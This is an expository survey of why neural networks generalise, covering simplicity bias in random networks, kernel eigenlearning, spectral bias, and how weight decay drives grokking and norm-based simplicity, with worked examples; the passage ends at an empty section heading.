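The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Consider a network with one hidden unit whose output is w₂ × max(0, w₁x), where each weight is −1, 0 or 1. Five of the nine settings contain a zero, and all five give the function that is zero everywhere. The other four settings give four different functions. If we pick a setting at random, the zero function has probability 5/9 and each of the others has probability 1/9, even though all nine settings are equally likely.

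P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. This prior depends on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, but not on training data. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated P(f) for networks that take seven bits as input and return one bit. Such a network computes a Boolean function, which is a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input. There are 2¹²⁸ of these functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In samples of up to ten billion random settings of the weights, all the functions with high probability had low complexity.

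### Why complex functions are improbable

Suppose someone knows a network's architecture and the distribution of its random weights, which a computer stores to a finite number of digits. Given enough time, she could go through all the settings, work out P(f) for every function, and give each function a codeword of log₂(1/P(f)) bits, rounded up. That codeword describes f. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is therefore at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus some constant c, which covers the description of the architecture and the procedure. Rearranging gives

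P(f) ≤ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᶠ⁾⁺ᶜ.

So if the architecture is simple, a function with no short description cannot have a high probability. One could build a network that computes the same complicated function whatever its weights are, but describing that network would take many bits, so c would be large.

This is one half of a result called the coding theorem. In 2018, Dingle, Camargo and Louis turned it into an approximate rule for many kinds of input-output maps, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues applied the rule to neural networks:

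P(f) ≲ 2⁻ᵃᴷ⁽ᶠ⁾⁺ᵇ.

Here K(f) is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot itself be computed, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Valle-Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. They wrote the 128 outputs as a string, with the inputs in a fixed order, and counted the new patterns that appear when reading along it, so repetitive strings score low. The measure does not detect regularities that involve no repetition, so it gives the binary digits of π a high complexity even though a short program can print them.

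The rule only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. A uniform prior, which gives every function probability 2⁻¹²⁸, also satisfies this limit, because no function needs much more than 128 bits. The coding theorem therefore cannot explain by itself why networks do better than a learner with no bias. Their advantage depends on how close the probabilities of simple functions come to the limit, which researchers have to measure.

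### Ordered and chaotic networks

The bias in these early experiments was hard to change, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varied the bias. The experiments used ten-layer tanh networks with 40 units in each hidden layer, and drew the starting weights from a bell curve with an adjustable spread, σ. When σ is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where each layer tends to bring similar inputs closer together. When σ is large, the network becomes chaotic, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

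Mingard and colleagues sampled 100 million settings at values of σ from 1 to 8, and the preference for simple functions weakened as σ grew. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set.

The networks with σ = 1 generalised well when the target function was simple, while those with σ = 8 had a much higher error on the same targets. Both did badly on very complex targets. Over 1,000 training runs from different starting weights, the σ = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target.

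### The number of complex functions

Even at σ = 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The number of complex functions counteracts this preference, since there are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. The probability P(K) that a random network computes some function of complexity K is the number of such functions times their average probability.

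If the average probability of a function with complexity K falls as 2⁻ᴷ, it cancels the growth in the number of such functions, and all levels of complexity are equally likely. If it falls slightly more slowly, as 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ, the total probability P(K) grows as 2⁰·¹ᴷ, and functions of 120 bits are together about a thousand times as probable as functions of 20 bits.

Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat for σ = 1 but concentrated on complex functions for σ = 8. The average function has probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so even a function 10²⁵ times as probable appears only once in about 34 trillion draws.

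They also restricted learners to functions up to some maximum complexity, using training sets of 100 inputs. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the data, and the error was lowest when the limit equalled that complexity. Above that point, error grew linearly with the limit for a learner that picked at random among the allowed functions that fit the data. We would expect this from the union bound, because the logarithm of the number of allowed functions grows in proportion to the limit. The error of the σ = 1 network hardly changed, because it rarely returned any of the added functions.

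A prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ resembles Solomonoff's, and Mingard and colleagues suggest looking for links between the two. Sterkenburg lists their paper among recent attempts to use Solomonoff induction to understand deep learning. His objection that every computable method approximates some universal prior applies here too, so the resemblance alone explains little. The explanation depends on P(K) as measured with a particular complexity measure and kind of network.

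### Predicting what training finds

All of this concerns untrained networks. A Bayesian with the prior P(f) who sees a training set S without noise would discard the functions that do not fit and keep the rest in their original proportions:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. One can draw from this posterior by choosing random weights repeatedly until the network fits the data. Ordinary training instead uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, and it need not give the same distribution.

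Mingard and colleagues compared the two by using the untrained networks to predict the complexity of the functions that the trained networks would learn. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, it fits 20 examples with a probability of about 0.12. For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target, multiplied the average by P(K), and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

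The predictions reproduced the main trends in the distribution of complexities for three targets, at both σ = 1 and σ = 8, and as the training set grew. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, since the calculation uses no information about gradient descent. However, the calculation does use the target function, to determine which functions are close to it. It also predicts only the learned function's complexity, and many functions with the same complexity disagree on new inputs.

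For training with squared error, Mingard and colleagues could also calculate the exact Bayesian posterior for infinitely wide networks. It closely matched the results of gradient descent on their small networks.

### Images and the reviewers' doubts

Mingard and colleagues next trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error rose when they increased the spread of the starting weights or the number of layers in these tanh networks. Lempel-Ziv complexity does not suit images, so they measured complexity by estimating how densely a function's decision boundaries are packed between the data points. By this measure too, random networks with a larger spread computed more complex functions. When they made the target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, the network with the stronger simplicity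 bias lost much of its advantage.

The image networks were too large for the Bayesian calculation. The spread of the starting weights also affects how gradient descent proceeds, so these tests do not isolate the effect of the prior as the Boolean experiments do.

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee rejected the paper in both rounds, mainly because nobody uses such small networks on seven-bit inputs in practice, and also thought the image results too weak to support the claims. In reply, Mingard and colleagues compared their approach to the Ising model, a model of magnetism that physicists use because it leaves out most of the detail of real magnets. Their networks could express all 2¹²⁸ functions, so there was still the puzzle of why they do not overfit. Mingard and colleagues also added a test with 128 input bits, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple functions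 but failed on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger spread did not generalise at all.

Another referee doubted that the question was still open. Infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Kernel theory already predicts generalisation from how well the target matches the patterns the kernel learns most easily. Mingard and colleagues replied that this theory shows how to calculate the error but not why real targets match the kernel. The referee accepted the revised paper. A third referee, who supported publication, asked for a statistical test of how well the Bayesian predictions agreed with the trained networks, and Mingard and colleagues added several such comparisons.

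The objection about size seems partly right. The experiments are good evidence that the prior explains why these networks generalise at all, but they provide little evidence about large modern systems. Mingard and colleagues leave open why one good network outperforms another, and they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training procedure adds.

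### Which networks have the bias

Simplicity bias depends on design choices. The preprint *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves in an appendix that the prior over functions becomes uniform in the fully chaotic limit. For infinitely deep tanh networks, the transition to chaos is at σ = 1. In the ten-layer networks the transition was gradual. P(K) was roughly flat below σ = 1 and began to depart noticeably from that shape only around σ = 1.5.

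Networks with rectified linear units, the kind in the nine-setting example above, have no similar chaotic regime, and the spread of their weights barely affects the prior. Even so, a larger spread made them generalise worse when they trained on squared error, though not when they trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Settings that strongly weaken the bias are rare in practice. This may mean that the bias is robust, or that practitioners have already abandoned the designs that lack it.

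According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Damien Teney and colleagues concluded more generally in 2024 that most of an architecture's weight space corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but need not be. On this view, the characteristic complexity depends on the architecture, and a network generalises well when that complexity suits the task.

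### Simple functions that networks rarely compute

The coding theorem gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still have a low probability. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that simple, low-probability outputs occur in many natural systems and in neural networks. This weakens the argument that networks generalise because both they and nature favour simplicity. If nature often produces simple functions that networks rarely compute, the two biases do not match.

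The flat P(K) is a partial answer. It shows that simple functions as a group receive a substantial share of the probability, but one simple function may still be much less probable than another.

The bias does not appear to be just a product of the Lempel-Ziv measure. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, and *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) gives a proof that does not use compression. The proof covers random wide networks with rectified linear units that sort strings of n bits into two classes. In these networks, the nearest string in the other class is, on average, at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bit flips away, which is about 4.8 flips for strings of 1,000 bits. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the nearest such string is almost always one flip away.

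Different measures of simplicity can disagree about a particular function. Parity, for example, has a very short program, but it looks as complex as a random function by the measure of De Palma and colleagues, because flipping any input bit changes its output. The evidence for "simplicity bias" therefore supports several related preferences, and predicting how a network will extrapolate requires knowing which of them applies.

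### Random logic circuits

In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) calculated the prior exactly for a simpler kind of layered machine. Each layer has k nodes, and each node computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all k nodes in the layer below. The output is then a Boolean function of the k inputs, and we can write that function as a list of 2ᵏ bits.

Adding a layer at the bottom sends each input to a random place in the old list, so each entry of the new list is a copy of a randomly chosen entry of the old one. If a quarter of the old entries were 1s, each new entry is a 1 with probability 1/4. The proportion of 1s therefore drifts at random as layers are added. Once a list is all 0s or all 1s, further layers cannot change it.

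With two inputs, a single random node gives one of the two constant functions with probability 12.5%. By Fink's formula, this rises to 72% after four more layers and 95% after ten. For larger k there is an intermediate stage, because the distribution over the other functions settles down about twice as fast as the constants take over. In this stage, every possible number of 1s is about equally likely, so a function with w 1s has a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴵ, where

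I = log₂(2ᵏ + 1) + log₂ C(2ᵏ, w).

This is the length of a code that states the number of 1s and then their arrangement. Fink (2026) adds in *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* that the bias peaks at a depth proportional to 2ᵏ, before the machine collapses onto the constant functions.

Fink says that depth drives the distribution "towards algorithmic probability", meaning a prior like Solomonoff's. This overstates the result, because a function's probability depends only on the number of 1s among its outputs. With seven inputs, a function with a single 1 has I = 14 bits. The function that copies its first input has 64 1s, so it has I = 131 bits, the same as parity or a list of 64 0s and 64 1s in random order. The model therefore favours lopsided functions, but it does not favour a regular pattern over a disordered one with the same number of 1s.

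Neural networks seem to favour simple functions beyond their bias towards functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard and colleagues sampled 100 million random settings of the weights in a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. Among functions with the same number of 1s in their output, simpler ones still tended to be more probable. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve slightly reduced this effect.

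### Narrow teachers

The example with nine settings favoured the zero function because setting one weight to zero made the other irrelevant. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use the same kind of redundancy to prove that random networks that fit the data usually generalise if some small network could have produced the labels. They call the small network the teacher and the larger, random network the student.

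Suppose both networks have one hidden layer, and each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the weights leaving all its other hidden units are zero. The weights entering those other units can then take any value. With d inputs, h* hidden units in the teacher and h in the student, this fixes only dh* + h weights, so a random student matches the teacher with probability at least

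p = Q⁻⁽ᵈʰ*⁺ʰ⁾.

For example, suppose the teacher and student networks each have 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden units, and the student has 1,000. Each weight can take 16 values, so specifying it takes four bits. Matching the teacher fixes 1,500 of the student's weights, or 6,000 bits, while specifying all of the student's weights takes 404,000 bits.

Now suppose we draw random students until one fits all the training data. We should need at most about 1/p draws, because by then a copy of the teacher will probably have turned up. In effect we are choosing from a list of 1/p functions that we could have drawn before seeing the data, so the union bound applies with a description length of log₂(1/p). Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the chosen student has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples exceeds

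(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

For the networks above, about 41,700 examples are enough to keep the error below 10% with probability 95%. Counting all the student's weights would raise that number to about 2.8 million. Among the students that fit the examples, the share with high error shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

Each additional hidden unit in the student has 101 weights but adds only one to the count. In deeper networks the advantage is smaller, unless every unit has a separate scaling weight that switches the unit off when the weight is zero. Continuous weights have no probability of being exactly zero, but Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar result for them in two-layer networks by assuming that the teacher separates the classes by some margin.

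The theorem explains how choosing weights uniformly can strongly favour some functions over others. It assumes that a narrow teacher exists. The procedure it analyses might take 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ draws, so nobody could run it at this scale.

### Drawing weights until they fit

Researchers can run this procedure, called guess-and-check, on small problems. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared guess-and-check and other gradient-free methods with gradient descent. When the training sets were very small, the gradient-free methods reached a test accuracy similar to that of gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise because good solutions fill much more of the weight space than bad ones, and that the bias of gradient descent is secondary.

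Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a function generalises depends on the true function as well as the training data, so nobody can define the volume of good solutions from the network and its training data alone. They regard simplicity bias as the more basic idea because its definition requires only the architecture and the distribution of weights, not the true function.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein repeated guess-and-check in 2024 with two classes and up to 32 training examples. The resulting networks generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent, and Peleg and Hein attributed the two methods' earlier agreement to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the weights and normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger training sets and applied methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space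 corresponds to each level of test performance. In many of their models, most of the weight space with low training loss gave networks that generalised as well as those trained by carefully tuned gradient descent, or better. In one example, the advantage over gradient descent disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. Guess-and-check cannot test this, because a network that guesses among ten classes would fit 600 labels about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. So they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count rare states of a system. It takes a random walk, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk is less likely to move to combinations that appear more common. Once it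 visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts.

They applied this to three networks with between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images. The number of weight settings that fitted every training image peaked at one test accuracy and fell steeply on either side, so a setting chosen at random from them would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. Gradient descent generally found settings with higher test accuracy, but its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew.

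Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent dominates when data are scarce, and that the volume of weights matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile the earlier results, but there are two reasons for caution. More data rule out more wrong functions, so two quite different learners that both fit the data may agree only because few alternatives remain. The largest training set also had only 600 images.

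Whether random weights are enough also depends on the network's architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied guess-and-check mathematically in matrix factorisation, a simple setting where a product of several matrices stands in for a network's layers. They proved that guess-and-check generalises better as the number of layers increases, but found that it generalises worse as the width increases.

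## How training chooses among weights that fit

Gradient descent often finds networks that generalise better than randomly drawn networks with the same training accuracy, so it must favour some weights that fit the data over others. Nobody can yet calculate this preference for a large network, but we can work it out by hand for a linear model, and the calculation shows how a small weight norm relates to simplicity.

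### One example and two weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example exactly. These pairs form a straight line in the plane of possible weights, and they give different predictions for the input (1, 0), where the model's output is w₁.

At each step, gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights stop at (1, 2), which fits because 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Starting from (3, 0), the prediction is already 3, so the weights move by 0.4 × (1, 2) and stop at (3.4, 0.8). For the input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.4.

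In both cases, the weights stop at the fitting point nearest to where they started. As Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir note in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), this holds for linear regression in general when the steps are small. If training starts from zero, the nearest fitting point is the one with the smallest weight norm. If it starts elsewhere, the final weights keep part of the starting point. Moving the weights along (2, −1) does not change the prediction for the training example, so gradient descent leaves that part of the weights unchanged. The start (3, 0) contains 1.2 × (2, −1), and so does the end, (3.4, 0.8) = (1, 2) + 1.2 × (2, −1).

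The smallest-norm solution depends on the units of the features, so it is not necessarily the simplest one. Suppose the second feature is a volume in litres, and someone records it in half-litres instead. The training input becomes (1, 4), and the smallest-norm solution becomes (5/17, 20/17), or about (0.29, 1.18). The prediction for (1, 0) falls from 1 to about 0.29, although the facts are the same. When the second feature's values are larger, a smaller weight contributes the same amount to the prediction, so the smallest-norm solution relies more on that feature.

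The solution also depends on how we write the weights. If we replace w₁ with a product u₁v₁ and w₂ with u₂v₂, the model can still compute exactly the same functions. The smallest value of u² + v² for a given product w is 2|w|, so minimising the sum of squares of the four new weights means minimising |w₁| + |w₂|. The solution is then (w₁, w₂) = (0, 2.5), which ignores the first feature and predicts 0 for the input (1, 0). Boursier and colleagues find that larger models of this type also tend towards sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero.

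A weight norm therefore measures simplicity relative to a parametrisation, much as program length measures it relative to a language.

### Kernel regression

Kernel regression extends this calculation to curved functions. It converts each input into a long, fixed list of features and fits a linear model to them, favouring weights with a small norm. The kernel uses these features to measure how similar two inputs are. Under suitable scaling, training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to kernel regression, so researchers use kernel regression as a first model of how networks learn.

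Given a kernel and a source of inputs, we can split any target function into independent components. An amount v of component i adds v²/λᵢ to the squared norm, where λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue (unrelated to the learning coefficient λ). A component with eigenvalue 0.1 therefore adds ten times as much as the same amount of a component with eigenvalue 1. As a result, the smallest-norm solution fits the data mainly with components that have large eigenvalues.

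Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive how much of each component the learner recovers. On average over training sets, it is the fraction

λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the same for every component and falls as examples accumulate. A ridge penalty is an extra charge on the norm that lets the learner fit the data inexactly. Without one, the fractions add up to the number of examples, and this determines κ. Each new example adds one unit to the total, and the components compete for it.

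Suppose the inputs have two independent features, drawn from bell curves with variances 1 and 0.1, and the learner fits a linear function to one example. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, so κ must satisfy

1/(1 + κ) + 0.1/(0.1 + κ) = 1.

The solution is κ = √0.1, or about 0.316. The learner recovers 0.76 of the first component and 0.24 of the second. If we rescaled the second feature to have variance 1, it would recover 0.5 of each.

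The learner also attributes to components with large eigenvalues some of the effects of components with small ones. Suppose the target depends on only one feature, and we scale it so that always predicting zero has a mean squared error of 1. Simon and colleagues' formula gives an expected error after one example of 0.16 if the target is the first feature and 1.58 if it is the second. For the second target, the error is higher after one example than with no examples, because the learner attributes most of what it observes to the wrong feature. Simon and colleagues show that this happens for any component whose eigenvalue is small enough compared with the others.

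The fractions add up to exactly the number of examples for every kernel, so a kernel can recover more of one component only by recovering less of others. Simon and colleagues regard this rule as a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem, because it averages over one complete set of independent components rather than over all possible functions.

A very short program can compute parity, but learners with rotation-invariant kernels need many examples to learn it. A rotation-invariant kernel gives two inputs the same similarity after we rotate both together, and the kernels for infinitely wide, fully connected networks are of this type. For strings of 21 bits, parity has the smallest share, or ties for the smallest, among 2²⁰ components, so after n examples the learner recovers at most n/2²⁰ of it. Getting the mean squared error below 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of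 all possible strings. A preference for components with large shares is therefore very different from a preference for short programs.

### Predicting real learning curves

The formulas for individual components are approximate because they treat the kernel's features as independent draws from bell curves. Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial problems and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predicted errors agreed well with those of kernel regression and of trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. In one experiment, the agreement remained good for networks only 20 units wide.

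To apply this theory to images, Simon and colleagues had to estimate the components and eigenvalues numerically from a large sample. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replaced that step with a formula for rotation-invariant kernels. They find the directions in which the data vary most and treat each component as a polynomial in the positions along those directions. The component's eigenvalue is a coefficient that depends on the polynomial's degree, multiplied by the variance along each direction the polynomial uses. If a direction appears squared, its variance is squared too.

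For example, suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.1, and the coefficient falls tenfold with each degree.

| Component | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Linear in the strong direction | 0.1 |
| Linear in the weak direction | 0.01 |
| Quadratic in the strong direction | 0.01 |
| Product of the two directions | 0.001 |

For this learner, how simple a polynomial is depends on more than its degree. A curve along a direction in which the data vary a lot is as easy to learn as a straight line along a direction in which they vary little.

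Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for data drawn from a bell-curve distribution, in the limit where the kernel is very wide or its coefficients fall very fast. They used it to predict learning curves, which show test error against the number of examples, on photographs of house numbers, ImageNet and an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. The predictions closely matched the measured curves, both for artificial targets and for the real labels grouped into two classes. The formula fails when the kernel is too narrow and, for some kernels, when the data vary in too few directions. It also works less well on MNIST and tabular data than on more complex images, whose statistics are closer to a bell curve.

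This is the most precise theory of inductive bias for real data so far, and it comes close to the kind of law that the simplicity proposal is meant to provide. The target, the kernel and some statistics of the inputs are enough to calculate the average function that the learner will return, which is the target with each component multiplied by its fraction. But the calculation needs the target, which Karkada and colleagues estimate from the labels. The components also depend on the source of the inputs, so the theory covers new inputs only if they come from the same source.

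### Which patterns training learns first

Gradient descent learns components with large eigenvalues sooner and from fewer examples, a tendency called spectral bias. In kernel regression with plentiful data, the error in component i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue and t is the training time. By time 10, a learner has learned almost all of a component with eigenvalue 1 but only 63% of a component with eigenvalue 0.1. Stopping training early therefore favours components with large eigenvalues, even if the final solution would include the others.

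Simon and colleagues use this to explain what Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues observed in 2020: after a given number of training steps, a network's test error hardly depends on the size of its training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. At first, they argue, training time limits which components the learner has picked up, so extra examples make little difference and the gap between training and test error is small. Once the learner has fitted the data, the number of examples becomes the limit, and further training makes little difference. Kernel regression on MNIST reproduced the pattern that Simon and colleagues observed in deep networks on CIFAR-10, including the point at which the curves for different training sets separate.

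Unlike kernel regression, ordinary networks change their features during training. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the same order still applies. They trained three-layer networks, each on a single polynomial of the inputs, and recorded how long each took to bring the mean squared error down to 0.1. The time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue from their formula, so the order held but the differences were smaller than in kernel regression. A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long, whereas kernel regression would need 100 times as long.

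The experiment is good evidence that a learning order worked out for kernels also holds for networks that learn features. But each network had only one pattern to learn, so the learning times do not show what a network does when two patterns both fit its training data.

### Weight decay

Most modern training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the example with two weights, the data do not affect the part of the weights along (2, −1), but weight decay at rate α shrinks it as e^(−αt). The prediction for (1, 0) is then close to 1 + 2.4e^(−αt).

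With α = 0.001, the model that started from (3, 0) fits the training example within a few units of time, while its prediction for (1, 0) is still about 3.4. That prediction falls to 1.88 by time 1,000 and to 1.02 by time 5,000. The training error stays close to zero during this fall, so someone watching only that error would think learning had already finished.

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported a dramatic case of this delay, which they named grokking. They trained a small transformer on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used in the functions modulo 19. The network soon fitted its training examples but did badly on the others, and it began to answer nearly all of those correctly only much later. Other researchers have since found that such networks gradually arrange the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding numbers corresponds to adding angles.

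*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) reproduces the delay between fitting and generalising with a linear model that learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Training moves the weights from (−1, 1) to roughly (0, 2) in about ten steps. These weights fit the example but add other numbers incorrectly. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves them to approximately (1, 1), which adds any two numbers almost correctly.

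### Drifting towards a smaller norm

The same two phases occur in much more general models. Boursier and colleagues prove that, as the decay rate α approaches zero, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, until it reaches a connected set of weights where the loss is flat. After a time of about 1/α, the weights start to drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

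Musat proves a similar result geometrically. The weights with zero training loss form the floor of a valley. Close to the floor, the gradient of the loss points almost straight across the valley, so the loss holds the weights near the floor without pushing them along it. Only weight decay pushes them steadily along it. Musat checked this in small networks trained on modular addition by comparing the actual weight changes with the predicted direction. The two agreed best while the test error was falling.

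Boursier and colleagues show the drift's effect on a problem where the target is a 20 × 20 table of numbers and the learner is given half of the entries. The table has rank 3, so 111 numbers are enough to determine all 400 entries. The learner represents the table as a product of two 20 × 10 matrices, so it could also fit the 200 given entries with tables of much higher rank. By about time 1, it had fitted them with a high-rank table that was wrong elsewhere. From about time 100, all but three of the fitted table's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, began to shrink towards zero. By about time 10,000, the learner had recovered the true table.

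The norm favours low rank here because the learner stores the table as a product. For a given table, the smallest sum of squared weights is twice the sum of the table's singular values. Minimising the sum of singular values tends to set many of them to zero. If the learner had stored each entry as a separate weight, the smallest-norm solution would have had a zero in every hidden entry.

The theorems describe the path of the weights and, as Boursier and colleagues point out, do not guarantee that the test error improves. In Musat's addition example, the data would be the same if the true rule were "double the second number". The weights (0, 2) from the first phase would then be exactly right, and weight decay would make the model wrong. Grokking requires a target that has a small norm in the parametrisation the network uses.

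### How far the account reaches

Weight decay may not be necessary for grokking, since several groups have observed grokking without it. In 2024, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues emphasised another explanation that covers those cases. When the starting weights are large, a network can fit its data by changing them only slightly, and it then behaves like kernel regression with fixed features. On this view, grokking is the later change to a solution with learned features. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues had found in 2023 that this change comes much later and less sharply without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues add that, as far as they know, grokking without weight decay occurs only in classification, where gradient descent continues to change the weights after the network classifies every training example correctly.

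The two explanations are compatible, since the drift towards a smaller norm can move a network from one kind of solution to the other. Neither shows that ordinary training involves a long delay. When Ziming Liu and colleagues produced grokking in image classification and sentiment analysis in 2022, they used small datasets and unusually large starting weights. Boursier and colleagues suggest that large starting weights lead to the delay because they make fitting fast but give a poor first solution.

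The proofs also leave out much of standard practice. The proofs by Musat and by Boursier and colleagues assume very small steps, a smooth network and very weak decay. Boursier and colleagues' theorem also excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because without decay their weights would grow forever. Rectified linear units are not smooth, so the proofs don't cover them, but Boursier and colleagues observed the two phases in a network of 100 such units trained to fit ten points.

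Practitioners usually train with more elaborate methods than plain gradient descent. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that, if the gradients are bounded, four common methods (SGD, AdamW, Muon and Lion) keep the squared norm of a weight matrix at each step to at most (1 − α) times its previous value plus a bounded amount ρ. The squared norm therefore eventually stays below about ρ/α, but it can still be far above the smallest value that fits the data.

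Randomness in training can also move the weights from one solution that fits the data to another. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues described in 2021 how the resulting noise makes the weights drift after the loss has reached zero. Loucas Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved in 2022 that this drift leads to sparse solutions in the linear model whose weights are products. Training can therefore favour properties other than small norm, such as sparsity.

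### Smallest norm and shortest program

So far the norm has favoured different things in different models, including small coefficients, sparse weights and low rank. Musat's 2026 theorem concerns a network in which it favours short programs. The network is a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly and can extend its working memory, so it can run any program. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. If we measure the norm as the sum of squared weights divided by δ², the smallest norm N(f) that computes a function f satisfies

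N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof needs the fixed step size because it makes every nonzero weight add at least 1 to this norm, so the norm is at least the number of connections in use. We can turn a network with N connections into a program by listing the connections. Each one takes about log₂ N bits for its address and a few more for its value, so the program has about N log₂ N bits. A network with a small norm therefore always has a short program.

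For the other direction, Musat stores a program in the positions of the non-zero weights within a large matrix. The positions of k non-zero weights can encode many more than k bits because there are so many possible arrangements. A small circuit reads the matrix entry by entry, and the rest of the network runs the program. Each non-zero weight again carries about log₂ K bits, so the two directions agree.

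The agreement holds only in the limit. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives a norm of about 50,000. With the matrix sizes in Musat's proof, the network would use about 375,000 non-zero weights, not counting the circuit that reads them. A construction with fewer weights may exist, but the theorem does not guarantee one at this size.

Two quantities whose ratio approaches 1 can also differ by many bits. Suppose that two functions fit the data and their shortest programs have 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 bits. Solomonoff's prior gives the first about 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the second, but the theorem does not establish that the first has the smaller norm. The theorem relates norm to program length only coarsely, and the choice between two ways of extrapolating may depend on a few bits.

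Musat also shows that training with weight decay could in principle compress data almost as well as the best two-part code. The ratio of the network's description length to the code's length would approach 1 as the tasks became more complex. The weight decay must have the right strength, which depends on the logarithm of the best code's length, though a rough guess at that length is enough. Training must also reach the global optimum, the best possible setting of the weights.

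Musat doubts that the result extends to a whole posterior because of what happens in increasingly large networks whose weights are drawn independently from a common distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm approaches zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still give a useful prior over programs. In networks without loops, random weights are more likely to produce simple functions, so networks with and without loops may differ here.

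Sterkenburg and colleagues object that researchers interpret an individual model's low norm as simplicity without a theorem connecting it to generalisation. Musat's theorem justifies this interpretation for this type of network and also yields an Occam bound. If a network with a norm of 10,000 fits a million examples perfectly, the main term in the bound on its error is about 0.13. The bound is useful only if a network with such a small norm fits the data, which depends on the target. The objection therefore still applies to the question of why real targets should have small norms.

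### Smallest norm and smallest circuit

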